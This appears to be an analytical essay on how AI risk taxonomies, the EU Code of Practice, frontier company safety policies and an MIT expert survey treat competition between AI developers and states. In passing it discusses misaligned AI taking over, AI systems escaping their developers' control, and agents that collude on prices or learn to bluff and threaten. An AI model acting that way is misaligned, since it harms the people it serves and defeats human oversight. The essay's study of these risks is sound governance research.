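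The 2025 International AI Safety Report also started from the high cost of development, but it emphasized how much the winner stands to gain more than the risk of ruin for the loser. The difference matters for predicting which developers will cut corners. A company that earns most of its money from other businesses can survive a failed model, so the threat of ruin should affect it less than it affects a start-up, though it may still want the gains from winning.

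Gipiškis and colleagues support the entry with citations and general reasoning but don't describe a specific company that shortened its tests. Their discussion of risk management is more concrete. Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, can take outside experts hundreds of hours, and the faults they find may delay the launch. Managers are therefore persistently tempted to move staff from safety to the product. At worst, the company keeps up an appearance of safety while doing little safety work. An auditor could check for this by comparing the hours the company set aside for red-teaming with the hours it used.

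One measure in the catalogue is to reserve enough people and time for risk management before deployment. A company can do this alone, and it would make the temptation harder to act on, but it would not change the rival's launch date.

Another item describes how competition can lead to misuse. Developers with similar models may disagree about how cautiously to release them, especially under competitive pressure, and if one releases its model without restrictions, malicious users can switch to it. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a model without restrictions, the chance that at least one does is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), and the caution of the others then does little to prevent misuse. The catalogue labels this item a "risk management measure", apparently by mistake, since the text describes a source of risk. Someone who searched only for risk sources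 would miss it.

Gipiškis and colleagues also have a list of harms, separate from their catalogue, and they associate two of these harms with competition between companies and countries. One is inequality, because whoever develops the best AI becomes disproportionately powerful, and the other is conflict between countries over imbalances of power. The catalogue's entry on competitive pressure is about poorly tested models and includes neither harm.

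Gipiškis and colleagues also propose several ways to classify sources of risk. They allow a source to be "partially intentional", which describes a hurried developer better than the MIT repository's codes for intent do. Like the repository, though, they have no category for incentives. They conclude that a list's completeness matters more than its organization. That is probably true for an engineer checking one product, but a government choosing which causes to tackle first needs to know what each one leads to.

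### When the competitors are AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-list approach to groups of AI agents (systems that act with some independence towards a goal). Its three failure modes depend on the agents' goals and on what people want from them. Conflict occurs between agents with different goals, while miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as when the pricing systems of rival shops keep prices high together.

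A second list has seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, such as selection pressures and poor information. Hammond and colleagues describe the factors as largely independent of the agents' exact incentives. This gives them a clearer reason to separate the lists than Uuk and colleagues had, because the agents' goals define the failures, while the same factor can operate under different goals. For example, agents that lack information about each other may miscoordinate if they share a goal, or fight if their goals are opposed.

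Competition is relevant to both lists. Selection pressures come from how developers train agents and how customers choose between them, and one of the dangers listed is "Undesirable Dispositions from Competition". For example, if a developer trains negotiating agents against one another and keeps those that win the most, the surviving agents will tend to bluff and threaten if those tactics win negotiations. When a company then uses them to bargain with another company's agents, conflict may result. Conflict is on the list of failures and includes military cases and extortion.

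Hammond and colleagues offer more evidence than the other overviews do, but the real events, earlier research and new experiments they use only illustrate the risks they describe. They noted in early 2025 that systems of many advanced agents were rare or confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses, so much of their argument extrapolates from simpler systems.

Hammond and colleagues explain in their introduction that competition between people also contributes to these risks, though they don't include it among the seven factors. Agents that act on their own and adapt have an advantage over systems that wait for a human, so businesses and armed forces have a reason to adopt them, and wider adoption leads to more interaction between agents. They also point out that making each agent serve its owner faithfully won't prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge. For example,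 two rival states could still go to war even if their military AI were perfectly obedient.

People can also want competition, because it guards against collusion. Requiring all agents to cooperate might reduce conflict but make price-fixing easier.

### An amplifier for every risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie, lists race dynamics first among five "risk amplifiers" that make every category of risk more likely and more severe. The other four are accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. The categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. The paper, published in September 2025, is the risks chapter of the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook project at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA).

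Grey and Segerie claim that racing increases each category of risk in a different way. Racing makes misuse more likely because powerful capabilities reach malicious users before developers have adequate security. It makes misaligned systems more likely to reach the public because developers have less time for research and testing. It increases systemic risks because companies build AI into critical infrastructure before society has adapted.

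The evidence for these paths is uneven. For misuse, the chapter's example is that language models able to write misinformation and malware became widely available in 2022 and 2023, before robust countermeasures existed. But the timing alone doesn't show that a race was responsible. A developer without rivals might also have released its model too early, because it didn't know what people would do with it. The example for systemic risks is better. Trading firms adopted fast algorithms before markets had adequate safeguards because speed gave them an advantage, and this contributed to flash crashes. Still, these firms were competing to use algorithms, so the example is weak evidence about developers of general-purpose AI. The chapter gives no historical example for misalignment.

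Grey and Segerie report that drug companies rarely race to the bottom on safety, even though they compete intensely and want to reach the market quickly. A regulator can reject a drug that hasn't been tested properly, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. AI has few equivalent checks, and customers find it hard to judge whether a model is safe. On this account, harm requires both competition and a missing rule. In the MIT repository, this cause would fall under two entries, competitive dynamics and governance failure.

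Grey and Segerie write that competitive pressure may lead a developer to release a system despite knowing its dangers, which they classify as indifference, and that it often causes collective action problems. Racing is therefore a cause of two other amplifiers, although they list all five at the same level.

The Ford Pinto shows how unclear the boundary between competition and indifference is. Hendrycks and colleagues cite its rushed design as an example of corporate racing, while Grey and Segerie cite the car as an example of indifference, because Ford calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall. Both may be right, since competition could explain the rushed design and indifference the decision to leave the cars on the road. Recording only one cause would leave out part of the explanation.

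An earlier web version of the chapter, CeSIA's *Risk Amplifiers*, listed seven amplifiers, with race dynamics sixth. I wouldn't read much into the move from sixth to first, because neither version presents its order as a ranking. The more important change is that the 2025 passage on race dynamics omits an argument by Allan Dafoe that the earlier text quoted. Dafoe argued that competition can make people sacrifice any value, not only safety. They might give up privacy and relative equality, and also workers' well-being if automation made joyless workers the most efficient ones. In these cases no AI system malfunctions and nobody uses one for a crime. The 2025 passage discusses only how racing worsens the three main categories.

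### Arguing for a cause one link at a time

An argument about racing can specify links between competition and other risks that a list leaves out. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, names five catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill at least 100 million people or cause comparable harm. Misaligned AGI could take over, people could use obedient AGI to dominate everyone else, and states could start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI. Successive disruptions could also weaken society until it collapses, or people could gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors do.

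The paper also discusses nuclear war in detail. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI could weaken deterrence by guiding fast autonomous weapons to command centres, finding hidden submarines and missiles, or shortening the time leaders have to check a warning. But AI progress could have these effects without a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum connect these dangers to racing by adding that rivals in a race put less effort into reducing risks, have less time to negotiate or calm a crisis, and trust each other less.

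Their evidence that military AI is dangerous is stronger than their evidence that racing adds to the danger. They cite 2024 work by Rivera and colleagues that found worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation in language models. For the claim that racing sacrifices safety, they rely on earlier literature, including the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues and the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues. The interim International AI Safety Report also cited the 2016 model. Several overviews agree that racing reduces safety, but they partly rely on the same few sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

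Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum link competition to misalignment more precisely than most overviews do. They use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their AI's capabilities stay within the range they know how to handle. Tests can show that a new system is about to leave this range, but the warning is useful only if the developer can stop, and a race makes stopping harder. So a developer might run every planned test and still release a dangerous system because the race kept it from acting on the results.

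Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of AI. In an invented example, a generation normally lasts 12 months and safety researchers need 9 months to learn how to control it. If a race doubles the speed of development, the next generation arrives after 6 months, when the researchers still have 3 months of work left. Supporters of racing reply that safety research needs capable systems, both to study and to do some of the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this for the sake of argument, but answer that researchers would have less time with the systems at every level of capability. This holds only if faster development doesn't speed up safety research by as much. If AI doubled the pace of safety research too, the researchers in the example would need only 4.5 months and would finish in time.

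### The missing links

The main advantage of two lists is that one cause can apply to many harms without any harm being counted twice. For example, if a rushed model helps someone build a weapon, that is a single case of misuse, with competition as a contributing cause. But to set priorities, people also need to know how much each cause adds to each harm. The invented figures below are for serious incidents in a decade.

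| Kind of incident | Expected without either cause | Added by a race | Added by poor training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Infrastructure failure | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All incidents | 7 | 3 | 2 |

An official responsible for infrastructure should deal with poor data first, because it adds two failures and the race adds only one, but for the government as a whole the race is worse. The tables by Uuk and colleagues don't show this difference because they give each source a single line. A full set of links would need up to 650 entries (13 × 50), which helps explain why a quick review didn't attempt it. The Atlas describes links from racing to its three categories but doesn't identify the strongest.

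Gipiškis and colleagues describe several methods that could fill this gap. One is bow-tie analysis, which uses a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its effects on the right, and measures that could interrupt each path. In their example, the event is a model telling someone how to make a bioweapon, and the causes include dangerous training data and a lack of fine-tuning before release. They don't include competition, which would fit one step further left as a reason for the developer to skip the fine-tuning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also tries to go beyond categories by setting out the pathways that lead to broad classes of catastrophe.

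Estimating the strength of each link would be much harder than drawing it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had no direct studies of AI companies to draw on, and a precise number based on expert guesses could easily mislead. But a rough label such as "well supported", "plausible" or "speculative" would be more informative than no label.

Separate lists of risks and amplifiers can also miss harms that a race causes without any AI system failing. Preventive war is the clearest example. A state that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance through AGI might bomb the rival's data centres before the AGI exists. Uuk and colleagues could classify the war under security, with geopolitical competition as its source. The Atlas has no obvious place for it, because nobody has misused an AI system, no system has pursued the wrong goal, and the attack doesn't come from AI's gradual spread through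 society. The race doesn't fit as an amplifier either, because it is enough to start the war without another risk to amplify.

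## What becomes of competition in rules and company safety policies?

Some lists of AI risks require a company to test its models for every risk listed. The EU has such a list in its code of practice for the most capable models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one in a safety policy. None of the four includes a race between developers. But the EU code and at least two of the company policies mention competition mainly as a condition on safeguards, so a rival's behaviour can change what a company has to do about the listed risks.

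### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers whose models pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense. Signatories must assess four risks for every such model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
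- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Under the Code, developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to animal welfare. They include concentration of power but not a race between developers or states, much like the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report.

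An appendix to the Code lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities of a model, 10 tendencies in its behaviour, and 13 features of the model or its surroundings. Competition between developers is not among them. The closest items are a developer's release strategy and poor infrastructure security, both of which could get worse if the developer rushes. The list also includes conflict, but only between AI systems.

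The Code doesn't list a race among its systemic risks because the AI Act defines those as specific to a model's capabilities. That definition doesn't rule out listing a race as a source of risk, since the Code's sources include external conditions such as the number of malicious people who might misuse a model. Gipiškis and colleagues had included competitive pressure in a similar checklist. The Code's list of sources is explicitly incomplete, so a signatory could add competition, but few companies would voluntarily tell a regulator that commercial pressure had made their own product more dangerous.

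The omission is poor evidence that the drafters considered a race harmless. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups that wrote the chapter, just over a year after his interim report put competition first among its societal risk factors.

### How the Code limits a race without naming it

Signatories to the Code may develop, sell or use a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. The Code makes no exception for a company whose rival has just released a riskier model. Each company has some discretion because it writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.

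Other measures in the Code discourage haste. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of the minimum time appropriate for most model evaluations, and signatories must give their evaluators enough staff and computing power. These measures would make it harder for a company in a race to shorten its tests. The Code also recommends incentives that discourage employees from taking excessive risks. But a company may release a model up to 15 business days before handing over its full safety report, if it has given the AI Office an interim report and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

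Many of a signatory's duties depend on what its rivals do, because they refer to the "state of the art", which the European Commission defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. If one developer invents a much better test for dangerous capabilities, the others may have to adopt it, but a careless developer doesn't lower the standard for the rest.

The other effect goes in the opposite direction. The Code's security commitment, which is mostly about preventing theft, doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. So if a rival publishes a powerful model, the Code lets every signatory with a weaker one stop protecting it. The exemption is fairly sensible, but the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare. A model could be worse than the free one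 at most tasks and still be better at designing a pathogen.

The exemption covers only security. Signatories with a weaker model still have to assess its risks and apply safety measures, such as filtering dangerous requests.

### What the three companies track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, focuses on three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm. In a separate May 2026 document on how its practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April 2026.

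| Company | Risks it tracks | Role of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI that improves itself | OpenAI may change its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | A duty to delay depends on Anthropic's lead and on its rivals' safety measures |
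| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, misalignment and automated AI research | The full benefit of its security measures depends on other developers adopting them |

Every entry in the middle column describes something a model can do or tends to do. A company can test for these before release, but no test of a model would reveal a race between developers or states. The DeepMind framework also covers much less than the four risk areas Shah and colleagues described, and it has no equivalent of their structural risks.

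The DeepMind entry on competitors is the mildest of the three. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures achieve less if others don't adopt them, which is true of most safety measures in a race. This is a reason to persuade other developers to adopt them, but doesn't by itself allow DeepMind to do less. An internal body has to approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model widely. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outsiders might therefore have trouble finding out whether competition affected a decision.

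### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

When OpenAI announced the 2025 framework, it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It set itself four conditions: it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

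The clause is most justified for misuse. If a criminal can already get the same help from a rival's model without safeguards, a strict filter at OpenAI mostly inconveniences honest users. The Code's exemption for models weaker than a free one relies on the same reasoning.

It works much less well for loss of control. If a rival's AI system escapes its developer's control, an escape at OpenAI is no less harmful, and the two dangers add up. One of OpenAI's three tracked areas is AI that improves itself, and much of the danger there is loss of control.

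Even for misuse, the condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because it applies to one company's adjustment at a time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival's unguarded model has a 5 percent chance of enabling a severe attack in a given year, and that a second developer relaxes its safeguards, adding an independent 0.5 percent chance. The total is about 5.5 percent, and the second developer could fairly say that it hadn't changed much. But if ten developers do the same, the total is 9.6 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.995¹⁰), nearly twice the original risk, even though each of them adds only a tenth of the risk that the rival's model poses.

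Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework's date. Some of the concern may be misplaced, because the conditions are fairly demanding and a public announcement would be embarrassing. But the clause covers only the safeguards that a high-risk model requires, so a company under pressure could quietly save time by spending fewer days on testing, without invoking the clause. The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

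### Anthropic's earlier pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, making a pledge that didn't depend on what anyone else did. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

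Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, it plans to keep its existing protections against people with basic scientific training using its models to make biological weapons. Its industry recommendations become more ambitious at higher levels of capability, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

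The change was smaller than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving its author's personal views on the update, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. What rivals did was therefore already a possible reason to rewrite the policy before 2026, and version 3.0 made it a condition within the policy itself.

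### When Anthropic would have to wait

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors affect Anthropic's duties. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI is automating the research.

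Dramatic acceleration means roughly twice the normal rate of progress. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the standard isn't met if AI only offsets a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

The last row of the table below isn't in the appendix. It describes what remains after the other three.

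| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
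| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor is careless, or the evidence about competitors is unclear | No specific commitment to delay |

Most overviews warn about a close race with at least one careless developer, which falls in the last row. One such developer is enough to remove the duty to delay. Suppose five competitors are close behind, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that its models are safe. The chance that all five can is 33 percent (0.8⁵), so Anthropic would probably be free to continue. Poor information also removes the duty, because a commitment that requires strong evidence doesn't apply when nobody knows what the others are doing.

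Conditional promises can still help. In the earlier example of two developers deciding how long to test, a developer raised its expected profit from $48 million to $70 million by cutting tests while the other tested fully. If each had promised to test fully only while the other did, and could check, then one developer cutting tests would lead the other to do the same, leaving both with $40 million. Both would therefore test fully. Anthropic hopes for something similar and writes that such commitments may help prevent an accidental race to the bottom. This only works if rivals make the same promise and can check one another's testing before release, which is difficult when much of the work is secret.

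The policy also has a procedure for decisions that rely on rivals' behaviour. In what it calls marginal risk analysis, Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to a danger that other developers' models create anyway. If the risk across the industry is high and the company uses this argument to justify going ahead, its public risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

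This procedure is more open than an unexplained exception, and it requires Anthropic to write down how competition influenced the company. Requiring Anthropic to report on its efforts towards regulation also partly addresses the race itself. But the report treats competition mainly as a justification for accepting risk, and the policy includes no measure of how much danger the race adds.

### Does pausing alone make things worse?

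Anthropic's main reason for the change is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in 2023. Like them, it wants common rules, but it concludes that it shouldn't bind itself in the meantime. It also recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers.

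GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another reason. Under the old policy, reaching a new capability threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. This could mislead the public about the risk. It is a good argument against tying severe consequences to a company's judgement of itself, but Anthropic could have kept the pledge and had an outside evaluator make that judgement.

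The collective action argument depends partly on how much a developer loses by falling behind. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which competition makes developers more careful because the company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the example of recruitment. He asks people who join because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then become more interested in the practice.

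Mowshowitz likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can lead on responsible practices while in second place. If that is right, a short pause that put Anthropic behind would reduce its influence much less than the policy suggests. A long pause might be different, since employees and customers could leave a company that had fallen several generations behind.

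Anthropic also treats the pace of its rivals as mostly fixed, whereas *Against racing to AGI* argues that one state's behaviour affects how likely another is to race. If Anthropic's releases push other developers to hurry, a pause by Anthropic would slow them somewhat, and the developers with the weakest protections wouldn't gain as much. Nobody knows how large this effect is. Anthropic fears that one developer will pause while careless ones move ahead. It gave up a firm pledge because it considers this likely, though it acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen".

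The EU Code instead removes part of a rival's advantage by applying one rule to all signatories, and the AI Act, on which the Code is based, covers every developer that sells such models in the EU. A company therefore has less reason to ask for an exception. But neither applies to a rival that stays out of the EU market, and that may be the rival a developer worries about most.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

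Outside these policies, the companies spoke much more directly about the race. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that. As in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised what it could do alone and asked everyone for the rest.

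In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Most of the essay's headings concern principles for legislation and what Anthropic has done voluntarily towards them. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei presents five central elements as a minimum for effective legislation.

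Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. In February, the company had dropped a promise to do something close to this. The policy still allows a pause, because a revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic might pause even when none of the situations in the appendix applied. But since the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also choose to end it, so the decision is only moderate evidence about what the company would do if a careless rival were about to overtake it.

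Pausing general release also leaves much of a race in place, because a developer can still use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one. Anthropic seems to have recognized this in a roadmap of 19 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, according to the roadmap, policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address the speed of development. The company planned to publish a policy framework on this by 15 January 2027. Under the scaling policy, such roadmap goals are public targets, not hard commitments.

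## What do expert ratings and counts of competitive dynamics measure?

A taxonomy can include competition between developers and states without estimating how much harm it might do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries to get such estimates for the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, although only about a fifth of the repository's source documents include them.

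The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

### How the experts rated the race

Experts rated the severity of a subdomain only if they said they knew about it. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, asked them how likely each of five levels of harm was "to occur from" that risk between 2025 and 2030. Each expert answered by dividing 100 points among the levels.

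| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

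The scale also covers eight other areas of harm, including privacy, the environment and democratic norms. The panel's mean severity for competitive dynamics was 3.49, the same as that of an expert who gave the five levels 5, 10, 32, 37 and 16 points, in that order.

Experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, organizations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures specific to AI. In the pragmatic mitigations scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

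| Subdomain | Experts claiming knowledge | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
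| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |

In the paper, the 16.6 percent is the average number of points experts gave to the top level, "Catastrophic", when each spread points over all five levels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, describes such figures as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic", which could be misread as the share who picked only that level. The average would be 16.6 if five experts each gave the level 16.6 points, or if one gave it 83 and the other four gave it none. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so the average may describe few of them well.

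The three risks tied at a mean severity of 3.49 could still differ in how much harm experts expected from them. Averaging gives the step from severe to catastrophic the same weight as the step from negligible to minor, though the first can mean millions more deaths and the second a few injuries. Catastrophe looks about 30 percent more likely from dangerous capabilities than from competition (21.5 ÷ 16.6), and the means match only because competition's raters put more weight on the higher of the remaining levels. This difference is uncertain, since the intervals overlap and the two groups of raters differed.

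A catastrophe on this scale can also be the sum of many smaller losses. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and one expert thought AI-enabled scams already cost more than that. Another calculated that a year's unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even if society was flourishing. An expert who rates competition as a high risk could therefore fear a war between rival states, or only expect rushed products to cost the world economy $20 billion a year.

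Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialize in AI risk and may be more worried than most, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The panel also had few members from some of the places that matter most for a race. Among experts for whom the study reports these details, 17 of 211 were in Asia and 9 of 227 worked for frontier AI companies. Experts in Beijing might well describe a race between the United States and China differently.

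The ratings also depend on what "existing practices" meant in late 2025. Anthropic was still pledging to pause if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that pledge three months after the last round. An expert who assumed the pledge would last might now rate the race as more dangerous.

### What does a score for a cause include?

Suppose a developer shortens its tests to beat a rival, and a terrorist uses the model to make a weapon that kills people. An expert could count the deaths under weapons, competition or both. Saeri and colleagues explain how to separate weapons from dangerous capabilities, but give no similar rule for harms that competition causes through another category. Raters saw the repository's definition of competitive dynamics, which mentions the release of "unsafe and error-prone systems" but not which of the resulting harms to include.

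The paper is also inconsistent about whether the categories overlap. Its supplement says the taxonomy was designed to be mutually exclusive, which mattered because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. A footnote in the main text contradicts this and is closer to how the repository describes itself.

In their written comments, some experts attributed harms to competition. One raised their scores after reading other people's reasons, because corner-cutting and pressure to deploy could cause quite severe harms. Another included among the harms the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and considered competition a major factor, presumably because companies want to keep users engaged. A comment on a different subdomain, loss of human agency, also cites suicides linked to chatbots, so the same kind of death can raise the ratings of two risks.

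Other experts left out indirect harms. One gave a low rating to the lack of transparency in AI systems because other categories better captured its consequences. The same reasoning would justify a low rating for competition, though the comment wasn't about competition. An expert on multi-agent risks similarly called such risks "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own.

The choice of rule can change a rating several times over. In the invented example below, only one of the three catastrophes can happen.

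| Kind of catastrophe | Total chance | Part that would not happen without a race |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an AI system | 10% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 6% | 4% |
| War to stop a rival's AI project | 2% | 2% |

An expert who counts every harm the race causes would put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 11 percent. One who counts only harms that fit no other category would say 2 percent, which is the chance of the war alone. If half the panel used each rule, the average would be 6.5 percent, even though the experts all agreed about the dangers and none of them believed that figure. A third expert might also count catastrophes that the race contributed to but that would have happened anyway, and give a higher figure than either.

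The Delphi rounds could have reduced this problem, because experts saw one another's reasons. But an expert who changes a rating after reading that competition underlies many disasters may have learned something about the world or adopted a broader rule for attributing harm to competition. The published averages don't distinguish between these explanations. The 16.6 percent is fairly good evidence that specialists expect competition to be involved in some very serious harms, but weak evidence of how much harm would disappear if competition ended.

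Competition may also have ranked so highly because it is a broad category. Someone rating a broad category can think of more routes to catastrophe than someone rating a narrow one, such as toxic content. Dangerous capabilities, the category that tied with competition, is also broad, covering harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidental failures. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but splitting competition into a corporate race and a military one might have produced two lower scores.

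The overlap matters most when estimating a total. If the four risks in the results table were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 58 percent. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 21.5 percent, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of calculation because they didn't ask about the chance of at least one catastrophe and the outcomes are probably correlated. One reason to expect a correlation is that a race could make several of the other risks more likely at once.

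All 272 experts were separately asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization, large-scale disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities. Competition wasn't in the top five. This may be partly because people outside the 68 self-declared specialists could vote, but the limit of three choices also makes experts weigh a cause against its effects. An expert worried that a race will lead to AI-designed weapons might reasonably choose weapons. One expert who included competition in their top three did so because it was upstream of many other risks.

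The paper's summaries are also inconsistent. The abstract lists competitive dynamics second among the five most severe risks, but the executive summary and conclusion list only the other four, without explaining the omission. Slides on AI incidents on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, include competitive dynamics among the top three severe risks but describe it as competition "leading companies to cut corners". This description is clearer about how the harm happens, but it omits states, which are part of the repository's definition, so it doesn't describe the risk that the experts rated.

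### Why did the race look so easy to mitigate?

Pragmatic mitigations reduced the estimated chance of a catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points, to 7 percent. This estimate fell by more than half, while the estimates for the other three risks in the results table fell by roughly two-fifths.

Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why some risks show larger reductions. Experts may consider a risk easier to reduce, measures against it may already be under way, or a risk with a high rating may have more room to fall. The last reason can't explain why the rating for competition fell by a larger proportion than the rating for dangerous capabilities, which started higher.

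One expert did think companies could slow the race fairly easily. Developers could jointly own an insurance company that sets minimum standards and polices its members, much as some industries insure themselves. This would be in their interest because a disaster at one company could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The government could help by making it easier for rivals to share incident reports. The expert was less sure about slowing competition between countries, where no such insurer would have much power.

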